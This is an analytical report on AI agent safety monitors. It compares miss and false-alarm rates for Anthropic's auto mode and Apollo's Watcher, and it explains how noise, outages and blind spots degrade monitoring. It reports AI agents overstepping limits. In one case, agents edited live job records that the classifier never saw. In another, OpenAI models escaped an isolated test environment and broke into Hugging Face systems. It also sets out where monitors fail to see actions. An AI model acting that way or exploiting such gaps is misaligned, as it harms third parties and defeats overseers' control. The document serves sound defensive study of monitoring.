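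| Task | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling jobs | 32 | 17 (53%) | 57 | 6 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 (93%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Across all four tasks, the gate missed 81% of unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It blocked the other 19%, but it also blocked 20% of safe actions, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. These totals slightly understate how well the gate can distinguish the two, because most of the unsafe actions came from one task and most of the wrongly blocked ones from another. In job cancellation, it blocked 47% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones, so it could tell them apart there, though only weakly.

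When the request involved an important system, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. That looks more like a lower threshold for flagging actions than a better ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues also found that the same agent safely completed 29.7% of 128 tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks.

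A second model, Claude Opus, labeled each action as safe or unsafe using the list of authorized items. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at the same error rate, about 30 of the full set of 253 labels would be wrong, which could change the miss rate further. The disputes mostly concerned edits that had no clear target or that changed items the user had authorized, so they are unlikely to explain a rate this high.

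### From 17% to 81%

Ji and colleagues emphasize that their rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests use such different cases. Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because version control lets the user review them later. In the stress test, some files in that folder held the live record of jobs or stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the record directly, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues saw no sign that the agent was trying to avoid the classifier.

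Separating these edits from the other actions shows how much they matter:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier read the action | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| Classifier never saw the action | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Leaving out the edits that the classifier never saw lowers the miss rate by 11 percentage points. The miss rate for the actions it did read is still 53 points above 17%, so full coverage alone would have left most of the gap.

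The choice of scenarios probably accounts for much of the rest. In Anthropic's real cases, the classifier's main weakness was deciding whether the user had consented to a particular action. Ji and colleagues built all 128 requests around that decision and placed authorized and forbidden items side by side. The classifier also lacked some of the evidence it needed. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes tool output, partly to protect the classifier from hostile text. Without that output, the classifier can't see a list of who owns each job, so a command to cancel a colleague's job can look the same as a command to cancel the user's own.

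The gate missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 78% when it covered a wide range. These results fit the explanation that a command that deletes one wrong thing looks more routine than a command that deletes many. Ji and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory, partly because the mix of tasks differs between the groups. They also state that the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap, but the published intervals overlap from 83% to 89%.

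The tests also define "unsafe" differently. Ji and colleagues count every action on an unauthorized item, including a single low-priority job that the user could easily restart. Anthropic's 52 cases contain only actions that a person considered bad enough to refuse or report. The stricter definition used by Ji and colleagues includes many small violations that nobody would have reported, and these are probably harder to detect. Their stress test is more relevant to users who want to know whether auto mode enforces the exact limits of a request, and auto mode did poorly on it. Anthropic's cases better represent the risk in ordinary coding, although they come from its own employees and may be easier to detect than average.

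The stress test used one agent model, one run per request and the April 2026 version of the classifier, which predates the changes that followed Apollo's test. Those changes may have lowered the miss rate on some of these scenarios. The exemption for file edits was still in place in October, when *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described auto mode.

### Apollo's figures for its own monitor

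Apollo also sells a monitor called Watcher, which works with Claude Code and other coding agents. Its design resembles auto mode's. Fixed rules decide about 55% of actions. A cheap model checks the rest and sends about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for the final decision. The stronger model scores severity from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (catastrophic), and by default Watcher blocks actions that score 6 or above.

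Apollo Research reports in *Announcing Watcher Live* that the default version of its monitor caught 92.9% of severe failures and blocked no benign actions. A cheaper version, Lite, caught 88.4%, with a false positive rate below 1%. The miss rates are therefore about 7% and 12%. Apollo inserted synthetic failures into real coding sessions to produce a test set of 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. Models labeled the severity of each call, and Apollo checked the labeling process against more than 100 handmade labels.

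"Severe" here means a score of 8 to 10, and "benign" means 1 to 3. Both rates leave out actions scored 4 to 7, including those at 6 and 7 that the default version is supposed to block. Apollo's example of a 7 is a force-push over a shared main branch, much like the action Anthropic used to illustrate auto mode's misses. The default version caught every failure scored 9 or 10, so all of its misses were at 8, the lowest severe score. We might expect more misses at 6 and 7, which are closer to the threshold.

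Apollo also chose the models and thresholds for Watcher by comparing their results on these evaluations, so the chosen version's score will tend to be somewhat better than its performance on new cases.

### Alarms that turn out to be false

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* examines false alarms rather than missed detections. It covers three monitors that judge records of an agent's run: AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard. In four combinations of monitor and test set, the share of alarms raised on safe runs ranged from 39.4% to 57.9%. Over all four, 239 of 510 alarms were false.

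This figure is one minus precision, the share of alarms that are false, although the paper calls it a high false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of all safe runs that are flagged, and it could be much lower. For example, with auto mode's published false positive rate of 0.4% and recall of 83%, about 46% of its alarms would also be false if one action in 180 were unsafe.

Raising the threshold would have done little to help these monitors, because a real alarm was only slightly more likely to score higher than a false one (average AUC about 0.55). When the researchers used the monitors' scores to pick the 104 alarms most likely to be false, 50 were false, about as many as in a random pick. With their own ranking method, they found 65. The 510 cases are all alarms, so they exclude the unsafe runs that the monitors missed and can't be used to calculate the miss rate.

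### Why these rates don't make a ranking

The main miss rates come from testers with different interests, who used different kinds of unsafe action:

| Monitor | Measured by | Unsafe cases | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Anthropic, its developer | Real actions that someone noticed | 17% | 0.4%, on separate data |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Ji and colleagues, independently | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |
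| Auto mode, August 2026 | Anthropic, with a research vendor | Planted, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, after Apollo's test | Apollo, working with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks | 7% | Not reported |
| Watcher, default | Apollo Research, its developer | Synthetic failures of severity 8 to 10 | 7% | 0%, on severity 1 to 3 |
| Watcher Lite | Apollo Research, its developer | Synthetic failures of severity 8 to 10 | 12% | Under 1%, on severity 1 to 3 |

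Auto mode has both the highest and the lowest miss rates in the table, so a low rate for another monitor doesn't show that it is better. Apollo measured a 7% miss rate for both Auto mode and the default version of Watcher, but the test sets were different, and only Watcher's result includes a false positive rate. Without matching false positive rates, we can't tell whether a monitor with fewer misses is more accurate or just blocks more actions.

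Even findings about how to build a monitor don't always hold from one test to another. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tools' output. Apollo found that Watcher did worse without the agent's messages. The companies used different models, instructions and cases, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Wu and colleagues show how much the test cases alone can affect results. They ran six existing safety systems, all with the same agent, on two benchmarks. On the first, where ordinary coding requests could lead to harm, 15% to 21% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. On the second, where the harm came from code inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 35% to 94% did. These percentages depend on what the agent tried to do as well as on what the safety systems missed. One of the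 six systems was a version of auto mode that used an OpenAI model as its classifier.

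## What does noise do to misses and false alarms?

Random error can reverse a monitor's verdict, leave the gate without a verdict, or shift the score that determines the verdict. The monitor in the worked example misses 100 of 1,000 unsafe actions and raises 990 false alarms on 99,000 safe ones. To compare the three kinds of error, we assume that 5% of this monitor's verdicts go wrong at random and that the agent proposes the same actions in each case. In practice, changing what the gate blocks can also change what the agent tries next.

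### Flipped verdicts

Suppose each verdict has a chance e of turning into its opposite, whether or not it was correct. The final verdict is then wrong if the original was wrong and stayed, or if it was right and flipped:

new rate = old rate × (1 − e) + (1 − old rate) × e = old rate + e × (1 − 2 × old rate)

The formula applies separately to the false negative rate and the false positive rate. When e is 5%, the false negative rate rises from 10% to 14% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5.9%. The flips make the monitor miss 45 of the 900 unsafe actions it had caught and catch 5 of the 100 it had missed, for a total of 140 misses. They also turn about 4,900 correct approvals into false alarms and remove about 50 existing false alarms, for a total of about 5,840 false alarms.

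Misses rise by 40%, but false alarms rise almost sixfold. The monitor was right about 99% of the safe actions, so nearly every flip among them creates a new error. Precision falls from 48% to 13%. An operator would probably notice the blocked work long before the 40 extra misses.

Random flips move every error rate toward 50%, so they lower any rate above that. Ji and colleagues measured an 81% miss rate for auto mode. Flipping 5% of its decisions at random would reduce that to about 78%, because the flips would block more unsafe actions than they would let through. Wrong labels in a test set distort measured error rates through the same arithmetic, even when the monitor hasn't changed.

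The formula applies to noise that arrives after validation. If a monitor was already noisy during validation, its measured error rates include that noise, and adding it again would count it twice. The share of verdicts that change when someone reruns a test also differs from e, because two runs that each flip independently with probability e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A 5% flip rate therefore produces 9.5% disagreement.

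### Missing verdicts, fail-open and fail-closed

A monitor can crash, time out or reply in a form that the gate can't read. A fail-open gate then allows the action, while a fail-closed gate blocks it. If this happens to a random share e of actions, the new rates are:

| | New false negative rate | New false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | old rate + e × (1 − old rate) | old rate × (1 − e) |
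| Fail-closed | old rate × (1 − e) | old rate + e × (1 − old rate) |

Applied at 5% to the worked example, the formulas give:

| | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Executed unsafe-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 100 | 990 | 48% | 0.1% |
| Flipped verdicts | 140 | about 5,840 | 13% | 0.14% |
| Outage, fail-open | 145 | about 940 | 48% | 0.145% |
| Outage, fail-closed | 95 | about 5,890 | 13% | 0.095% |

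The fail-open outage lets through the most unsafe actions and is also the hardest to notice. Recall and the false positive rate both shrink by 5%, so precision doesn't change, and the gate's log shows about 1,800 blocks instead of 1,890. A fail-closed outage is obvious within minutes because work stops.

The two gates differ only on the 5,000 actions without a verdict. About 50 of these are unsafe and 4,950 are safe, so failing closed blocks 99 safe actions for each additional unsafe one it stops. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would block 999. The monitor's accuracy doesn't affect this ratio, which depends only on the actions without a verdict. An operator could also fail closed only for actions that nobody can undo, such as bank transfers, and fail open for the rest.

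Missing verdicts can be much more common than 5%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, studied language models that judge the quality of other models' answers. In a pilot that asked for verdicts in free text, software couldn't extract one from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. At that rate, the monitor in our example would miss 316 unsafe actions with a fail-open gate, or raise about 24,500 false alarms with a fail-closed one. Ayyagari fixed the problem by having the provider's interface enforce the output format.

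In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran into the same problem with models that judge records of agents' behavior. They asked the models for a set format but did not enforce it. Even with up to two retries, parsing failures made 55 of Gemini-3-Flash's 300 cases unusable.

Not all of these failures are random. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent the same 100 requests to a DeepSeek model in ten sessions over two days, and one request produced the same malformed reply all ten times. If a gate fails open, an action that caused such a failure would pass every time, so it would be a blind spot. Two checks in Zhu and Zhang's test software also failed open on unrecognized input, and each spoiled a round of measurements. They recommend that a check refuse any input it can't parse.

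Missing data also affects monitors that don't use language models. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) gives the examples of Mars Science Laboratory messages that arrive out of order and drones that lose telemetry. This loss of telemetry can cause false readings, and engineers then have to tune the monitors by hand.

### Noise in the score

Flips and outages affect clear cases as often as doubtful ones, but noise in the score changes the verdict only when it moves the score across the threshold. The verdict will flip half the time for an action whose noise-free score is exactly at the threshold, and almost never for one whose score is far from it.

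Consider a monitor whose scores have mean 0 for safe actions and mean 3 for unsafe ones, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, and the monitor misses Φ(2.33 − 3), or 25% of unsafe actions. Now add independent noise with mean 0 and spread n to every score. The means stay where they are, but the spread of each class grows to √(1 + n²), so:

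- False positive rate = 1 − Φ(threshold / √(1 + n²))
- False negative rate = Φ((threshold − 3) / √(1 + n²))
- AUC = Φ(3 / √(2 + 2n²))

| Spread of the noise | False positives, same threshold | Misses, same threshold | Misses, threshold reset to 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 25% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 36% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 5% | 32% | 58% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 15% | 38% | 84% | 0.83 |

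Adding noise of spread 1 without changing the threshold raises false positives fivefold, but raises misses only from 25% to 32%. False positives rise so much because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the safe scores, where a little extra spread pushes many more safe actions past it.

An operator who sees five times as many false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold. Bringing the false alarm rate back to 1% means raising it from 2.33 to 3.29, which is above the average unsafe score, and the monitor then misses 58% of unsafe actions. In the example of 100,000 actions, misses would rise from 250 without noise to about 580, even though the number of false alarms would return to normal. The AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, so a developer who tracked only the AUC could easily overlook the change.

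The operator can reduce this kind of noise by taking k independent readings of each action and averaging the scores, which shrinks the spread of the noise by a factor of √k. Four readings would halve the spread from 1 to 0.5 and cut misses at a 1% false positive rate from 58% to 36%. More readings could not bring misses below 25% at that rate, because safe and unsafe scores overlap even without noise.

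In practice, verdicts do seem to change mainly on close calls. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each comparison in the Arena-Hard benchmark and found that 4.9% of its verdicts flipped. Among comparisons with at least one flip, the rate was about 40%. This rate is higher partly because it excludes comparisons with no flips. But if flips were spread evenly, most comparisons would have had an occasional flip, and there would not have been a small group with a rate near one half.

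### Different verdicts on identical input

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict half the time.

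The remaining variation probably comes from the servers. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This alters the rounding, and a tiny difference is enough to change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

How much noise remains varies widely between models. Ayyagari had models judge the quality of answers at temperature zero on a single cloud platform, and measured flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weng and colleagues found a similar range when models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. Verdicts differed between identical runs in 0.7% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate was still 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

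### A preregistered test that the observers failed

Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a language model could predict which partly finished arithmetic solutions would turn out to be correct. They preregistered the study, meaning they fixed its pass marks before collecting data. The judging model, or observer, first had to give consistent readings. It failed to do so in two separate campaigns, so they never ran the main study.

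In one campaign, the observer gave each of four solutions a probability of being correct, then did so again in the same session. Zhu and Zhang required a typical correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings but measured 0.40, although the probabilities had changed by a median of only 0.007. In a typical group, the closest two solutions had scores less than a billionth apart, so a tiny change could reverse their order. The choice of tasks contributed partly to this, since in about 84% of them the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect.

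In the other campaign, an observer ranked ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 byte-identical requests the next day and required 99 identical rankings, but got only 78. The model's name and every other recorded detail of the service were the same on both days, so an operator checking the records would have seen no sign of a change.

A 22% disagreement rate would greatly overstate the noise in most gates, because one swap anywhere in a list of ten counted as a disagreement, whereas a gate needs only a single yes or no. The observer's first choice was the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of its pairwise orderings were the same.

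Zhu and Zhang ran follow-up tests to find the cause. Agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between days, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to the model changing overnight. Four providers had typical agreement rates between 74% and 88%. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Disagreement was 1.3% when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. They tested only one model on one server, and they don't claim that load explains the results from commercial providers. If monitors behave similarly, a developer who validates one on a quiet server will underestimate its noise at busy times.

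In a simulation, combining five rankings into one raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%, but more consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. When Zhu and Zhang planted arithmetic mistakes of known size, the observer usually ranked the correct solution higher. For large off-by-one errors, however, it did so in only 12 of 36 comparisons, worse than chance. Combining rankings would make the observer favor the wrong solution more consistently in such cases.

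### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In use, a monitor rarely receives exactly the same text twice. Two users can ask for the same thing in different words, and if the monitor's verdict depends on the wording, that adds noise.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 monitors on 1,220 agent steps from AgentDojo. They changed only the user's request and kept the agent's actions the same. They used six English versions of the request: one with typing errors, four rewritten by a language model in different styles, and one rewritten by a person. As a placebo, they also made a version that changed only the spaces.

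The placebo, which changed only the spacing, altered up to 12.7% of a monitor's verdicts. Averaged over the six rewordings, general-purpose models changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than with the placebo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, changed 12% to 15% of its verdicts when the request was reworded and 12.7% with the placebo.

Misses hardly changed either. Recall fell significantly for only one model with one style, by 1.3 points. False alarms changed somewhat more, and not always in the same direction. Polite, wordy requests lowered one small model's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

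This is reassuring, but the test may have been too easy. The best monitor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request, apparently because the record of the agent's steps contained everything it needed. Wording could matter much more in cases that depend on what the user agreed to, such as those auto mode often gets wrong.

Rewording the text being judged had a far larger effect in an earlier study. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open models that classify chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of the replies that a model had confidently scored as unsafe were scored as safe in at least one paraphrase, while fewer than 1% of those confidently scored as safe switched to unsafe. If this carries over to monitors of agents, rewording would mostly produce misses.

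The rate is probably lower in practice, for several reasons. A reply counted as flipped if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict. With ten paraphrases and a 5% chance for each, about 40% of replies would flip at least once. Many of the percentages are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few replies were in the unsafe group. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the reply's meaning. The "unsafe" labels came from the classifier itself, so some flips may have corrected false alarms. For example, one classifier gave an unsafe score to the harmless refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

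Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe then fell to about 10% on average for the larger models and 7% for the smaller ones, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose by about 2.5%.

Weng and colleagues reworded a monitor's written rules for what counts as unsafe, and three annotators certified that the meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the disagreement between identical runs, and rearranging the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini-3-Flash's. For GPT-5.4-mini, 7% to 9% of verdicts changed, but identical runs disagreed nearly as often.

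An operator usually writes the rules once and keeps them for months. Errors caused by the rules' wording therefore recur on the same actions, and rerunning the monitor won't remove them. Wording causes random errors only where it varies from case to case, as it does in users' requests.

### Noise in the evidence

The noise so far has affected only the monitor, but poor sensor data can degrade both the monitor and the system it watches at once. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found this in *Lost in Fog* with Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images and explains its plan in words. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with artificial noise, fog or changes in brightness. The alarm went off if the explanation differed by even one word from the one for the clean images. A scene counted as unsafe if the planned path moved more than 5 meters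 from the path planned from the clean images.

| Noise level | Unsafe scenes | Recall | False positive rate | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (typical camera noise) | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 | 82% |
| 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.744 | 83% |
| 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.717 | 84% |
| 70 (severe) | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 | 85% |

Recall fell by almost 19 points between noise levels 10 and 30, then recovered slightly, leaving it 15 points lower at level 70 than at level 10. The false positive rate rose at every step, increasing more than sixfold over the same range. Heavy fog degraded performance about as much as noise at level 30.

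The fall in recall understates the harm, because the noise also made the driving worse. The alarm missed about 80 unsafe scenes (4% of all scenes) at noise level 10 and about 517 (26%) at level 70. The formulas for flips and outages assume a fixed base rate of unsafe scenes, so they would not have predicted an increase this large.

Precision rose slightly over the same range, from 82% to 85%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the alarm is reliable when it goes off, but precision stayed high only because most scenes had become unsafe. If the share of unsafe scenes had stayed at 18.8%, the recall and false positive rate at level 70 would have given a precision of 35%.

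Moving each point of the path by only about 0.6 meters would also be enough to reach the 5-meter limit, because the paper's formula combines the shifts at all 64 points into one distance. The alarm also needs the explanation for a clean image of the same scene, which a car in real fog wouldn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

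## What is a blind spot, and where do blind spots come from?

Random errors can affect any unsafe action, while a blind spot hides one class of them nearly every time.

### How a blind spot changes the miss rate

If a monitor never flags a share b of the unsafe actions, then:

miss rate = b + (1 − b) × miss rate on the other unsafe actions

Suppose the monitor in the worked example stops detecting database deletions, which make up 5% of the unsafe actions. It now misses all 50 deletions and 10% of the other 950 unsafe actions, for a total of 145 misses instead of 100. There are still 990 false alarms. Total flags fall from 1,890 to 1,845, but this drop is no bigger than the chance variation we would expect between two batches of this size, so the operator can't detect the blind spot from the alarm count.

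The fail-open outage described earlier also produced 145 misses, but with the outage the monitor would still catch about 86% of each kind of unsafe action. With the blind spot, it misses every deletion and catches 90% of other unsafe actions.

Testing can reveal the problem only if the test set contains the missing class. If the set has no deletions, the measured miss rate stays at 10%, and adding more cases of the same kinds only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Drawing the cases at random from real unsafe actions helps, but a small sample can leave out a rare class. A sample of 52, the number of real cases in Anthropic's test of auto mode, has a 7% chance of containing no deletions if they make up 5% of unsafe actions, and a 59% chance if they make up 1%.

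The share b also depends on the agent's work. If the agent moved to a job where half of its unsafe actions were database deletions, the same monitor would miss 55% of all unsafe actions.

Lowering the threshold can't catch actions that never reach the monitor. Even if the monitor flagged everything it read, its recall would only reach 95%. If the monitor reads the deletions but gives them very low scores, a low enough threshold would catch them, but it would also flag most safe actions.

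A developer could try to fix a blind spot by using a better model to judge the same evidence, giving the monitor more evidence about each action, or having it check actions it currently skips. Which fix works depends on why the monitor misses that class of actions.

### Evidence and alarms that never arrive

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to language model applications. In one version, a detector correctly reported that a model's output contained a forbidden pattern. The toolkit let the output through anyway, because nobody had connected the detector's result to the decision to block.

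*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduced this failure and 17 similar ones from 11 groups of software projects. For each one, Liao placed a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the data that a later repair had changed. Liao then ran the unrepaired and repaired versions and checked whether the monitor saw the marker and whether the system acted on it. A case counted only if the unrepaired version failed one of these checks and the repaired version passed it.

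The failures fall into four types, according to where the path from evidence to decision first broke:

| Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence sits in a different part of the data from the one the monitor reads | 5 |
| Adapter | The monitor's result doesn't lead to the intended action | 5 |
| Authority | Two records of the same event disagree, and the monitor relies on the wrong one | 4 |
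| Surface | The software accepts a new kind of input, such as images, that the monitor doesn't inspect | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 affected enforcement, for example by letting through output that the repaired version blocked. The other four removed evidence from an evaluator, a safety prompt or a log.

A miss rate measured by feeding examples straight to the detector would not include these failures. Ordinary software tests may not reveal them either. Liao ran such tests on five of the cases, and they passed because the application still worked. In the NeMo case, the detector's output was already correct, so a better model would not have helped. The fix was to add the missing connection.

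We can't estimate how common these failures are from the 18 cases, because Liao searched for repairs that seemed likely to qualify. A random batch of 55 code changes contained no confirmed case. Liao also didn't establish that any of the monitors had worked in an even earlier version, so we can't conclude from these cases that software updates broke them.

Sometimes no monitor examines an action. Solozobov (2026) proposes a check for this in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*. Each risky step in the log of a run must have a score from a named monitor. If any risky step lacks one, the run fails.

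Solozobov demonstrates the check on two invented logs from a payments agent, each with three risky steps. In the first log, the monitor scored all three steps, so coverage was 1.0. In the second, it scored only one, leaving a transfer and a record deletion unscored, so coverage was 0.333. The same monitor appears in both logs, so a reviewer who checked only whether a monitor was in place would have accepted both.

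Solozobov stresses that full coverage is not the same as accuracy. A monitor that gave every action the lowest possible score would pass the coverage check. A system with a failure like the one in NeMo Guardrails would probably pass too, because the check only establishes whether each action has a score, not what the gate did with that score.

Developers can also leave actions uncovered on purpose, as Anthropic does with auto mode's exemption for file edits. OpenAI's choice to run some tests with less monitoring had more serious results. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach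 as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) explains that these evaluations lacked the protections OpenAI typically uses for deployed models. OpenAI believes those protections, which include monitoring the models' reasoning, would probably have flagged the behavior.

OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the records from the incident. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the system "would have flagged a multitude of the models' dangerous actions". This supports the view that missing coverage was a large part of the problem, but we can't tell from "a multitude" what share of the dangerous actions the system would have missed.

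An alert that nobody acts on does no more to prevent an attack than a missed detection does. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, but the company failed to act on this and other warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack on Hugging Face began on July 8.

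The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers both problems and includes more monitoring of the models' reasoning, better alerts and a centralized process for responding to incidents. Wider coverage is the right fix for actions that no monitor was reading, but the monitor still has to judge those actions correctly. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who found that AI analysis of the incident was "often missing key details" or wrong. Explaining a complicated incident is harder than flagging it as suspicious, so we can't infer a miss rate from his criticism, but it is still a reason to test the monitor's judgment separately from its coverage.

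### Monitors that record the wrong variables

A monitor can receive every action and still record nothing that distinguishes bad actions from good ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that reduce each step of an agent's run to a few dozen numbers. These numbers describe the text the agent produced, how certain the model was of its words, which tool it called and how long the step took. The monitors learn what is usual from healthy runs and raise an alarm when a new run differs.

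Dubey inserted faults into 874 runs. The monitors detected 74% of the behavioral faults, such as an agent repeating itself or drifting from its goal, but only 27% of the content corruption faults, in which the agent receives the wrong document or garbled data. An agent working from the wrong document can call the right tools in the right order at the usual speed, so most of the recorded numbers look normal.

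Adding nine measurements of content, such as whether a search result is relevant to the query, raised detection of content corruption from 27% to 58% and detection of behavioral faults from 74% to 79%. When the new and old measurements shared a single false-alarm allowance, detection of content corruption reached only 45%, so some of the gain to 58% may have come from accepting more false alarms. The benefit also varied by software framework. The new measurements made no difference in frameworks where the corruption never changed the text the monitor received.

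A wrong but plausible value is even harder to detect. If a tool returns a price of $48 when the true price is $84, nothing in the record of the run shows the error. Dubey concludes that only an external reference, such as a second source for the price, can reveal this kind of error. Neyman and Pearson's result implies that a better model reading the same record would do no better.

Dubey's detection rates are mostly for unreliable work rather than unsafe actions, and the faults were artificial. The monitors did worse on the few failures that arose naturally. They caught one of three fabricated results and raised false alarms 36% of the time in healthy runs at the same temperature setting. The pattern was similar on a benchmark of unsafe runs created by others, where the monitor detected 51% of cases in which an agent used excessive access rights but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information.

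Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found the same weakness in checks that agents write for themselves. The agents wrote programs to play video games, manage servers and compile reports. Each program then ran without the agent, and only its built-in checks could call the agent back. Cao and colleagues changed the environment in ways that cut the program's performance by more than half, and counted the failures that its checks didn't report.

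The checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in another game, 64% in server management and 89% in the report task. They caught all eight failures in a fifth setting, a survival game.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. Cao and colleagues then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check never produced a result, and no alarm went off when rescues fell to zero.

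To find out whether the missing variables were to blame, Cao and colleagues kept each program fixed and added checks on other statistics from its records:

| Share of failures missed | Original checks | Plus informative statistics | Plus unrelated statistics | Plus 32 random statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Server management, all seven models | 65% | 4% | 63% | 4% |
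| Kangaroo, the other game | 48% | 20% | 48% | 15% |

The informative statistics were ones that had changed when other programs were run under the same change in the environment. Choosing them required knowing what the change was, but the random sets of 32 statistics worked just as well, presumably because they usually included a few informative ones. Unrelated statistics barely helped, so the number of checks alone doesn't explain the improvement.

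Cao and colleagues applied a better alarm rule to the same verdicts, comparing each Seaquest check's failure rate with its normal range, but still missed 61% of failures. Misses fell to 15% when they also counted how often each check passed, while false alarms rose from 3% to 4%. In the diver example, the number of passes would have dropped to zero.

A stronger model can repair this kind of blind spot, but in these experiments it did so only after being told what the checks were for. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph telling Codex that it would be called back only if a check failed. Its miss rate on new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the report task. In Seaquest, every new program now checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Three open models given the same paragraph for the report task still missed between 84% and 100%.

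Cao and colleagues told Codex to track every kind of object and the range of every number. The resulting monitors caught every Seaquest failure but raised alarms on 99.8% of normal episodes, so recording everything was not a good substitute.

These are failures to do a task well, which may be easier or harder to notice than unsafe actions. The exact miss rates are also uncertain, because a few changes caused most of the failures. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest. When Cao and colleagues allowed for this, only the report task had a miss rate reliably above one half.

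### Violations that only a second run reveals

Suppose an assistant serves several companies from one system, and it tells a user that an order will go to 14 Mill Lane. If the address came from another company's records, the assistant has leaked private data. But the conversation could look identical if the address were the user's own. One way to find out is to change the other company's data, rerun the request and see whether the answer changes.

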